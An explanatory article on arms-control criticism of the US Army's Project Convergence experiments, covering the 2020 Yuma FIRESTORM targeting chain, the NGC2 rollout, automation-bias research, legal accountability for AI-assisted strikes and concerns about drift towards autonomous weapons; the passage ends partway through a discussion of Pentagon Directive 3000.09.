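# Criticism of Project Convergence in arms-control and autonomous-weapons debates

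## What is Project Convergence, and who has objected to it?

Project Convergence is a series of experiments in which the US Army connects sensors, artificial intelligence (AI) software and weapons so that its forces can strike targets faster. The first took place in 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground, a weapons range in Arizona, and the sixth ended in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California. It began as an Army event but now includes the other US services and several allies. Project Convergence is the Army's part of a larger Pentagon plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2, or CJADC2 since the plan took in allies), which would link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one command network.

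Arms-control campaigners and scholars have cited Project Convergence as an example of how AI may weaken human control over force even when a person still approves each strike. Few have written about it at length. Most of the criticism that seems to apply to it concerns other systems or military AI as a whole, so it matters which critics named the project and what information they had at the time.

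### One engagement at Yuma

The Army demonstrated the 2020 system to senior officers and reporters in late September that year. C4ISRNET (2020), a defence-technology news site, and Stars and Stripes (2020), a newspaper for US troops, both described what appears to be the same scenario, an engagement that began with a satellite and ended with an artillery round.

A satellite in low Earth orbit took images of the desert, where the Army had set out mock-ups of enemy tanks and air-defence weapons. The images went to a ground station in Washington state. Software combined the sensor data and classified one object as an air-defence weapon, and its position appeared on a digital map used to track friendly and enemy forces. FIRESTORM, an AI program that works within the map software, then compared the target with the available weapons. It took account of terrain, distance and the number of other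 threats, gave the target a high priority and recommended a long-range cannon. A commander approved, and the gun crew fired at the target, 40 kilometres away. Everything from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

The two reports disagree about which software classified the targets. C4ISRNET credits Prometheus, a separate AI system at the ground station, while Stars and Stripes credits FIRESTORM itself. C4ISRNET's version fits better with a later paper, *Project Convergence* (Murray and Hagner, 2021), which describes FIRESTORM as a program that sets a target's priority, recommends the best weapon and keeps friendly aircraft and fire out of each other's way. General John Murray then led Army Futures Command, which was in charge of the project, and Richard Hagner was on his staff. In both versions, software had proposed what the object was, how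 much it mattered and what to shoot it with before the commander was involved. In some engagements, though, operators had already sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found, and an Army official told C4ISRNET that the system's accuracy was still improving.

The Army's main claim was that it had cut the sensor-to-shooter time, here the time from collecting data on a target to ordering a weapon to engage it, from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Officials added that the result depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. Other figures from the same event are less exact. Stars and Stripes put the whole satellite-to-cannon sequence at under a minute, and Murray and Hagner wrote that 10 to 20 minutes had fallen to less than 30 seconds. All of these are the Army's own figures, from tests on its own range against dummy targets. The Army did not plan to add live opposing troops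 and network jamming until the following year, as Thomas Spoehr of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted at the time (Spoehr (2020), in *Project Convergence*).

The Army wanted to strike faster because it was preparing for a war against an opponent about as well armed as itself, meaning China or Russia. In such a war, the side that finds and hits the other first has a large advantage. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the Yuma event, said the Army would "put fires on the enemy faster than the enemy fires on us". He also expected the software to save ammunition and let soldiers stay hidden longer while other weapons fired.

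Coffman told reporters that the technology to take the human out of the loop already existed, but that the Army would not use it that way. Murray and Hagner said that having a human make the decision was Army policy. They added that the debate over where the human should be in the loop was important, but "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

### From Yuma to a whole division

About 500 Army personnel took part in 2020. The Army brought in the other services in 2021, and the plan for that year's Pacific scenario included Air Force F-35 fighters and the Navy's Aegis combat system. The Army made the event multinational in 2022 and did not hold it in 2023. Capstone 4, in February and March 2024, had 4,000 participants, including forces from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to *Meet the New Military-Industrial Complex* (Klare, 2024).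 The same six allies returned for Capstone 5 in March and April 2025.

By then, much of the work had little to do with targeting. In *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal*, Magnuson (2025) counted about 250 technologies in the series. The Capstone 5 trials he described included moving wounded soldiers, delivering supplies by robot and clearing mines with small drones.

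Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new software and communications system, is the part of Project Convergence that matters most for the later criticism. Older Army systems each served one function, such as artillery, supply or airspace, and did not share data well. NGC2 puts the data from all of them in one place. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes four layers of NGC2 in *Army Modernization* (2026): the applications soldiers use, the data those applications draw on, the computing and storage underneath, and the radios and satellite links that move information. The Army showed an early version at Capstone 4. At Capstone 5, it ran a "proof of principle" with a unit of about 500 people (Heininger, 2025, *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*).

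Capstone 6 expanded the use of NGC2 to a full division. From July 20 to 29, 2026, about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used it at Fort Irwin against a live opposing force, and the Army tried more than 90 technologies alongside it. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) drew on four days of observation and conversations with dozens of soldiers. The soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications. They also said that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed. A few soldiers kept their antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

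The Army still declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on the last day of the event. The headquarters of I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, was to receive it next, though officials said hardware that had performed badly might not be included. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the system's lifetime cost.

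This is faster than the Army expected in 2020, when Stars and Stripes wrote that a decade might pass before soldiers at the main combat training centres, including Fort Irwin, used anything like FIRESTORM. NGC2 does much more than FIRESTORM, and the Army's announcement of the Capstone 6 results does not mention the older program, so an objection to the 2020 software applies to NGC2 only where the two systems do the same job. They overlap in targeting. The Army says NGC2 has shortened the "digital kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, so that soldiers can engage more targets in less time. Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll argued, as Coffman could have at Yuma, that whoever senses, processes and strikes fastest wins.

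The reported faults also have some bearing on human control. An overheated radio is a maintenance problem, but a commander who cannot see all the relevant data is less able to question a recommendation. DefenseScoop did not report how often anyone at Fort Irwin rejected or changed a recommendation.

### Decision support or autonomous weapon?

Much of the argument about the project turns on four terms.

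- A **decision-support system** is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept, change or reject.
- An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.
- **Human in the loop** describes an arrangement in which a person must approve each use of force before it happens.
- **Meaningful human control** is the campaigners' standard, and it asks for more: the person must have enough information, time and authority to make the decision to use force.

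The satellite-to-cannon chain at Yuma was a decision-support system with a human in the loop. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish software that describes a situation, software that predicts what may happen next and software that prescribes a course of action. FIRESTORM recommended weapons, which puts it in the last group, the closest to making the decision itself. Having a human in the loop did not necessarily mean that the commander had meaningful control, since, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, a person's presence does not guarantee the quality of their involvement.

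Other trials in the series came closer to using autonomous weapons. Spoehr reported that in 2020 a Gray Eagle drone acquired a target and tried to order a second Gray Eagle to drop a munition on it, but failed because the network connection was lost. Spoehr does not mention a person approving that order, but someone may well have, since C4ISRNET reported that the Army kept a human in the loop for all its AI engagements. At Capstone 4, an Army official described the Hive drones on show as prototypes for an offensive swarm that would work together after "very limited control from a human operator". That could mean that nobody steers the drones or that nobody approves what they attack, and only the second would make them autonomous weapons.

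### The critics who name it

Laura Nolan wrote the most direct criticism of Project Convergence. She is a computer programmer who resigned from Google over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. She then joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, and became a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign published her article *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* in 2020, shortly after the Yuma event.

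Working from public reporting, Nolan doubted that an operator could make a sound decision about a newly detected target in under 20 seconds. She conceded that the system "may not be quite what many of us think of" as an autonomous weapon, because a person still made the decision, but called it a significant step towards one. She said she had picked it because it was timely and well reported, and because other major militaries were exploring the same thing.

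Michael Klare has returned to the project more often than anyone else. He is an emeritus professor of peace and world-security studies, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association in Washington and the defence correspondent of *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. His report for the association, *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), gives Project Convergence only a few lines, in a chapter on the automation of nuclear command. His essay *The Future of AI Is War*, published later that year, lists it among the "building blocks" of a computer network that might one day command all US forces. He fears that such a network could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In his account of the Yuma test, computers send fire instructions to the artillery, but he leaves out the human approval that both C4ISRNET and Stars and Stripes reported.

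In March 2024 Klare visited Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, as one of about 20 journalists invited during Capstone 4. He heard very little there about the dangers of relying too much on AI, and he left thinking that human control over these systems was "diminishing rapidly". His account fairly reflects the mood among the officers and contractors he met. It is weaker evidence about how people made targeting decisions, because he attended a day of briefings and weapons demonstrations and does not describe watching anyone approve or refuse a strike.

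Few critics beyond these two discuss the project. Marijn Hoijtink, a political scientist in Amsterdam, mentions it in passing in *‘Prototype warfare’* (2022). She objects to treating war as an experiment, because if every failure counts as a lesson learned, no failure ever counts against the programme, and the people attacked suffer the consequences. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, came close to expressing this view of failure when he told reporters at Capstone 6 that there would be failures in the desert, "and that's good". But he also said the Army would walk away from equipment that did not perform as promised. Hoijtink's concern about the people attacked does not apply to an exercise in the Mojave, where nobody is being attacked.

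Spoehr, by contrast, worried that the project would grow too big and too public to be useful to the Army as an experiment.

Criticism that names Capstone 5 or Capstone 6 seems to be very rare, if any exists, though campaigners are still concerned about AI targeting. In June 2026, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). That month, Human Rights Watch asked states for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Both appeals are about military AI in general.

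The most likely explanation is that critics now have real wars to write about. In 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues chose Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as their cases, partly because they were prominent in the debate.

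## How much of the decision is left to the person who approves the strike?

A person approved each strike at Yuma, so the argument is about how much that person really decided. Nolan doubts that anyone can decide well in under 20 seconds. She adds that the operator may see very little, because soldiers could use a smartphone app to order a drone to strike. The operator may also get no credit for stopping to check, because the system is built to shorten the time between detecting a threat and destroying it. Nolan asks whether the operator is just pressing an "I-believe button" while the software makes the real decision.

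She asked whether operators might show what is called automation bias, accepting an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, but she had no evidence of how anyone at Yuma had behaved. She complained that the public reports did not describe the design of the interfaces, what operators learned about the software's shortcomings, or how the Army made sure they had enough time and context. She also objected that the Army had joined parts of the system without lengthy safety recertification.

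### What the operator could see

The worry about small screens applies to only part of the project. Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* (2020), which Nolan quotes, describes the smartphone app, which soldiers on the ground could use to point a passing drone's sensors, change its course or have it strike a target. FIRESTORM ran mainly on laptops. In *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021), published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, FIRESTORM's manager, Ketula Patel, said the phone version was less mature as a decision aid. C4ISRNET reported that operators could open images and live video from the map before approving a recommendation with a few mouse clicks, but nobody reported how often they opened them.

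How much a person sees also depends on the weapon. In Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020), Coffman said FIRESTORM could turn a vehicle's roof-mounted gun towards a target, but the gunner then looked through the sights and decided whether to fire. Artillery crews do not see what they are shooting at, so whoever confirms an artillery target relies on what the sensors collect and the network delivers.

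Colonel Toby Magsig, who planned and ran the 2021 event, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that automatic position reports used 96 per cent of the network's bandwidth on some days. He wanted to keep capacity free for the pictures that commanders need before they use lethal weapons. But he expected commanders in the next war to make decisions using "small amounts of data" instead of the full-motion video they had in the last one. These limits support Nolan's concern better than the smartphone does, because an enemy who jams the network reduces what the approver can check.

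She was largely right about the silence on training and interfaces. One exception is Breaking Defense's *‘Improvised Mode’* (2020), which she also quotes. It listed how much data a commander needs "to make the right call in combat" among the questions the Army could not yet answer. There may have been little training to report. According to AFCEA's article, soldiers would use FIRESTORM for the first time in 2021. If so, the operators in 2020 were presumably people close to its development, and the event could hardly have shown how ordinary soldiers cope with its mistakes.

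### Safety checks and nightly repairs

Nolan's complaint about recertification relies on two quotations, neither of which is about the software that identified targets. The first is about a plug-and-play interface for fitting new equipment pods to a Gray Eagle drone. Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who ran the Army's work on future aircraft, said it had saved at least 12 to 18 months. In the second, Major General Peter Gallagher was talking about radios that the Army had bought to improve communications within an infantry brigade and was now using to carry targeting data. The interface could be connected to the targeting software, because one of the Gray Eagle's payloads, Dead Center, identified targets on board the drone. But Breaking Defense does not mention Dead Center, so it is unclear whether the Army used the interface to fit it.

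She had better evidence available. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, Murray described the equipment at Yuma as "very immature technologies" and said that people were recoding software every night to fix problems. Operators learn when to distrust a system by seeing where it goes wrong, which is difficult if it changes overnight. *Lessons learned*, Roque's report for the defence publisher Janes, describes several misfires in front of the Army's leaders on 23 September.

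None of this is alarming on a test range with dummy targets, where the U.S. Army was looking for faults. The complaint is stronger against NGC2, which the Army declared ready to scale after ten months of prototyping. More than 60 companies contribute to the system, and the Army intends to keep adding and dropping suppliers. Each change could alter how far an operator should trust a recommendation.

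### Did the operator really have under 20 seconds?

Nolan treated the 20 seconds as the time available for a decision, but officials and reporters used that number and similar ones for different parts of the process. Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, also gave figures at the same think-tank event as Magsig.

| Source | Before | After | What the time covers |
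|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense, quoting Murray | "Tens of minutes" | Less than 20 seconds | From a satellite or drone detecting the target to the artillery opening fire |
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | From collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage |
| AFCEA | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying data to soldiers; later in the same article, "decision-making time" |
| Richardson | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" | From seeing the target to rounds landing on it |
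| Roque | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | The "decision-making cycle" |

The other accounts do not support the idea that a commander used to deliberate for 20 minutes and now has 20 seconds, although the phrases "decision-making time" and "decision-making cycle" suggest this. Richardson's 14 minutes comes from a different task, ordinary training at Fort Irwin in which a soldier spots the opposing force coming down a valley. His "seconds" also cannot mean 20 seconds for a long-range cannon, because even a shell that averaged a kilometre per second would need 40 seconds to travel 40 kilometres.

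Much of the time saved came from removing steps in communication. Fox News, which gave the 20 seconds as the best result "in some cases", reported that target coordinates no longer had to go through a higher headquarters before reaching the weapon. C4ISRNET reported that operators normally had to phone each other to avoid firing two weapons at the same target, and that FIRESTORM handled this coordination for them.

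A simple sum shows why the difference matters:

total time = data transfer + computation + human review

Suppose the old process took 20 minutes, with 14 minutes to pass the data along, 5 to identify the target and choose a weapon, and 1 for a commander to review the result. (These numbers are invented.) If a new network passes the data in 10 seconds and software identifies the target and chooses a weapon in 4, the commander can keep the full minute and the total still falls by 94 per cent, to 74 seconds. But if the Army insists on a total of 20 seconds, the commander has 6 seconds to review the result.

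So a much faster process does not necessarily mean a rushed decision. But Nolan's premise holds for the runs that met the 20-second figure. Murray counted the time until the artillery fired, and C4ISRNET counted it until someone ordered the weapon to engage. Both events come after the human approval, so the approval and all the other steps must have taken place within the 20 seconds.

None of these accounts reports the review time. The Army may well have it for 2021, when more than 300 analysts and data collectors worked at the event and planners considered both system logs and observation of how soldiers used the technology. Even that figure might not apply in a war. Everyone at Yuma knew that the targets were mock-ups, so a quick approval could do no harm. In a war, people might take longer, or feel that they could not. The sum also omits the chance that somebody at a headquarters relaying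 coordinates may notice a mistake. Relaying is slow, but a direct link to the gun removes that chance.

### Pressure to keep up with the machine

Whether commanders keep a minute to decide on a strike depends partly on why time is short. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that people make scarce.

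Leaders' time to respond to a warning of nuclear attack is inherently scarce. A missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and no policy can lengthen its flight. Software that detects the launch sooner might give leaders more time to think, but they would have to use some of it to check that the software was right.

Superiors induce scarcity when they press people to work at the machine's pace. An example is Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which anonymous military sources described to *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said automation raised the number of potential targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. One said that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants, mainly to check that the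 target was male.

These allegations are disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The Gaza reports are also not evidence about the US Army. The two 20-second figures match by coincidence, since the Gaza source was describing the human review alone and the Army the whole chain from sensor to weapon.

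Some of the Army's time pressure is unavoidable. Richardson said that speed helps soldiers survive because they can shoot and then move, and an enemy launcher may move as well. Driscoll went further when the U.S. Army announced the Capstone 6 results in July 2026, claiming that the fastest side wins. This is a fair description of an artillery duel, but it is less helpful as guidance for someone approving targets because it gives no reason to slow down when a target looks doubtful. At the same announcement, LaNeve put more weight on judgment, saying that command was still about "a commander understanding the fight and acting on it".

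Faster software can also create pressure without a deadline, by producing more targets to approve. An officer who receives 60 recommendations an hour has a minute for each. At 180 an hour the officer has 20 seconds, unless the Army assigns more people to the job or lets some targets wait. The Gaza sources described such a backlog and a reward for clearing it. There are no similar reports about the Army judging soldiers by how many strikes they approve.

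Amoroso and colleagues mention another incentive that fits Nolan's argument and applies even without a quota. An operator who wrongly overrules the software will probably take the blame, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Checking recommendations is therefore risky for the operator, even when there is plenty of time.

### Do soldiers defer to the software?

The best evidence on automation bias among future US officers comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 at West Point, the Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or younger and had some university education.

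Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from three features, such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when someone switched to follow wrong advice from the AI, and they used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer.

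| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The second row is more useful, because nobody can follow bad advice in a round where the advice is good. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores. Adjusting for practice scores matters a good deal because 52 per cent is hardly better than chance when there are two possible answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment, so the cadets' greater skill does not seem to explain all of it.

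This is evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It also supports one of Nolan's demands. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the test described the adviser as extensively trained and tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in training. Telling operators how reliable a system is apparently affects how they use it, and Nolan could not find that information in the reports about Yuma.

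The study by Kahn and colleagues only partly answers this criticism. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas the commander at Yuma became involved after the software had classified the target and recommended a weapon. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake and no pressure to act quickly in order to win. Kahn and colleagues did not compare short reviews with long ones. Even at their lower rate, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that an army could instruct its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A test of individuals would not detect that problem, which is close to Nolan's point about a system built for speed.

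People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. In their experiment, they found aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups. That figure is probably too high. Only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so it seems to include many people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

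Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the software, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. It reports that people were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that there was no evidence of automation bias, though it warns against relying on a single study. A person may trust software less than a human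 colleague and still approve its recommendation too quickly.

No published experiment seems to have tested Nolan's argument by varying the time soldiers get to review an AI's targeting advice. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants gave significantly more weight to AI advice under time pressure, which may have made the effects of bad advice worse. But the AI's help also seemed to offset some of the harm that time pressure did to their work overall. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at the case before getting its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. If soldiers behave the same way, the cadets' first look may have protected them, and a 20-second chain that begins with the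 software's answer would remove that protection.

More time would not solve what an article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence journal, calls the "triage trap". A system filters out the alternatives and presents a single best target, so the commander can only approve the one on the screen. Even a careful commander with no bias towards machines could fall into this trap. The article proposes requiring systems to show other targets, competing explanations or their own uncertainty, even if this slows them down. FIRESTORM recommended the best weapon for each target, and the accounts of Yuma do not mention whether operators also saw the options it had ranked lower. The West Point test could not have revealed this problem, because it always showed both possible answers.

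## Who is responsible for the strike, and would a treaty on autonomous weapons apply?

Nolan doubts that anyone could find out what went wrong if software and a commander together chose the wrong target. She quotes Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about drones and military AI and calls tools of this kind "lethality enabling systems". He argues that without standards and rules for algorithmic accountability, there is no good way to tell whether a wrongful killing came from poor data, human error or deliberate aggression. An officer might have followed faulty software in good faith, or used it as "a convenient veil" for a killing he intended.

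Holland Michel's argument depends on the standards being absent. An army that kept the right records could answer at least part of it.

### An ambulance mistaken for a launcher

In a hypothetical case based on the Yuma engagement, sensors detect a vehicle, software classifies it as a missile launcher, FIRESTORM recommends a cannon, and a commander approves the strike. The vehicle is an ambulance, and the shell kills everyone inside.

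At Yuma, human approval covered the identification of the target as well as the choice of weapon. Coffman told Breaking Defense that "a human must confirm that those are enemy or a threat" before anyone fired. So the commander in the hypothetical case has formally confirmed the identification, even though software made it.

Whether the commander has committed a war crime depends on what the commander knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states, sometimes accepts recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk. The same strike could therefore be a war crime under customary law but not under the Rome Statute.

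| What went wrong | Who might have committed a crime | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The software had learned from too few pictures of ambulances, and nobody had noticed | Probably nobody | Training data and test results |
| The developer knew that the software confused ambulances with launchers and kept quiet | Possibly the developer | Test reports and messages to the Army |
| The commander knew of the fault and approved without opening the drone video | The commander, if recklessness is enough | Warnings to operators and a log of what the commander opened |
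| The commander recognised the ambulance and approved anyway | The commander | The images on the screen and evidence of motive |

In all four cases, the system would log the same recommendation followed by the same approval, so an investigator with only those two entries could not tell the cases apart. The investigator would also need to know which version of the software was running, especially if people were changing it every night, as they were at Yuma. Even a perfect log would not fully settle the last case, because it would show what was on the screen but not what the commander recognised.

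The Army had to keep track of several systems. FIRESTORM and the AI system in Washington state shared some data, so a mistake in one could reach the other. NGC2 has dozens of suppliers, so an investigator would have more companies to question.

It is harder for a state than for an individual to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The 1907 Hague Convention on land war makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and a violation can oblige it to pay compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But somebody must show that the attack broke the laws of war, which is difficult if the attackers took reasonable precautions and made an honest mistake.

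### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

The first row of the table shows what lawyers call an accountability gap, in which people have died who should not have and no court can convict anyone. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen and an adviser to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, thinks critics of autonomous weapons make too much of this gap. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that it counts against a new weapon only if it is larger than the gap human soldiers already leave.

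That gap is large. In one of his examples, which is almost the case above without the software, a soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank. The soldier has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot has also committed no war crime if dozens of civilians arrive while the missile is in flight.

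Heller also thinks that involving many people can make it easier to hold someone responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about the problem, but a programmer who knew could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime. A court might disagree, because aiding a crime ordinarily requires that someone else committed it, and here the officer did not.

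His argument is about weapons that act without approval, and it is easier to make for Project Convergence, where an identifiable person approved each strike. But it does not establish whether people or machines make more of the mistakes for which nobody is held responsible, and Heller expects machines to become more accurate than people.

Schwarz and Renic, replying to him in the same journal, show that some of his evidence for this is weak. One accuracy figure, 94.78 per cent, came from a technology company's own material. Another, of nearly 95 per cent, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure is much evidence of how well software would recognise a camouflaged launcher, or an ambulance parked beside one.

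Another reply rejects comparing people with machines. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that armies mostly combine the two, so their errors are hard to separate. People choose the training data, and the software then shapes what people decide. Statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong are also lacking, so it is hard to say that machines do better.

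Bo accepts that the gap already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. The law mainly punishes intended harm, and governments have shown little will to investigate unintended harm. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless, because the targeting specialist blames the commander for pressing for a low casualty estimate and the commander blames the intelligence. When AI is involved, both can also blame the software.

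She also worries that courts will punish the wrong person. In some aviation cases, automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot. The commander at Yuma was in a similar position, as the last person involved in a decision that software had largely prepared. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so it is unclear how courts will rule.

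Heller is right that an honest mistake is not a war crime, whether a person or a machine made it. But Bo's account fits Project Convergence better, because people and machines there would jointly produce a wrongful strike, and comparing their error rates would not show who should have caught the mistake. She offers no finished rule, but she expects the law to depend more on failures of supervision and on whether the people involved could have foreseen the risk. In the ambulance case, the most important record would then be the warnings the Army gave its operators.

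### Approval without control

A person can be legally answerable for a decision while having contributed little to it. Schwarz and Renic describe officers using Project Maven who could authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They argue that the laws of war assume a human being who understands what killing means and can take responsibility for it, and that repeatedly pressing "Accept" does not meet that assumption.

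Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that cannot pass laws. They said AI can influence the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final one (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance.

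Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She cited Ukraine, where she said AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. Her testimony was expert opinion about military AI in general, not a measurement of what operators do. But she described the accountability problem more precisely than Nolan did. If the approver lacks the information or time to disagree, a record of the approval identifies someone to blame without showing who made the mistake.

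A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 has become part of this debate. It happened during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and by March *Military Times* had written that it cast a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. That does not show that software selected the school, and AI's role, if it had one, does not appear to be publicly established. An outdated database entry can lead to a strike on a school without any AI. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how the building was listed in the targeting data, how old the data were, whether software or a person proposed the target, and what the approving officer saw.

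The Minab strike was a combat operation, not a Project Convergence event, and it took place five months before the Army tried NGC2 with a full division at Fort Irwin. It shows how much harm misidentifying a target can cause, but it provides no evidence about the reliability of the Army's experimental systems.

### A step towards autonomous weapons?

Nolan's other long-term concern is that the 2020 system, which she accepts was not an autonomous weapon, is a step along "a slippery slope" towards one.

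This argument is convincing only if the last step, removing the human, is technically easy and somebody has a reason to take it. The step does seem technically easy. FIRESTORM could already send target data directly to a weapon's fire-control system and, with some vehicles, point the gun, leaving a person to confirm the target and pull the trigger. Bo also notes that engineers could modify a decision-support system so that it no longer waits for a human.

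When the Breaking Defense reporter suggested in 2020 that the AI might also fire the weapons, Coffman replied that this was "nowhere on the scope" and that the Army was committed to keeping a human in the loop. This was a clear promise about the experiment he was running, but as a brigadier general he could not bind later commanders to it. It also did not cover what the Army would do if an enemy was the first to give up human approval.

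People in the arms industry were already predicting that the promise could not last. Shortly after the Yuma event, Patrick Biltgen of Perspecta, a technology contractor, told Aviation Today that drones would "eventually, absolutely" have to act without a human in the loop. He said an enemy who knows that a person must approve each strike will jam every frequency, leaving the drones no way to get approval. Vern Boyle of Northrop Grumman, a large weapons manufacturer, said too many missiles may arrive at once for people to decide on each one, so he expected people to supervise the system and switch functions on or off instead.

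Both men worked for companies that stood to sell such systems, so their confidence is not surprising, but their reasons are still worth taking seriously. The Army met a mild version of Biltgen's problem at Yuma, when a dropped connection prevented one Gray Eagle drone from directing another's attack. Boyle's example partly describes existing practice, since navies have long used automatic guns such as the Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles. This does not mean that an army will stop having people approve artillery strikes on vehicles, because a parked launcher may leave time for approval that a missile about to hit a ship does not.

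By 2024, the pressure was more visible. Coffman, by then a lieutenant general, told reporters at Capstone 4 that the use of unmanned weapons systems had grown tenfold since the previous event. The Hive swarming drones that Klare heard about there were another sign of this pressure, although it is unclear whether a person would still have approved their targets. Senior Pentagon officials were still promising that humans would remain in the loop for critical combat decisions.

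The evidence supports part of Nolan's argument. The Army has built and tested most of what an autonomous weapon would need, and jamming gives it at least one practical reason to stop waiting for human approval. But there seems to be no public evidence that it has removed human approval from the chain it demonstrated in 2020. Current Pentagon policy would not necessarily stop the Army from doing so.

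### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

That policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon last rewrote it in January 2023, and Oliverio's report still treated that version as the relevant one in September 2026. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

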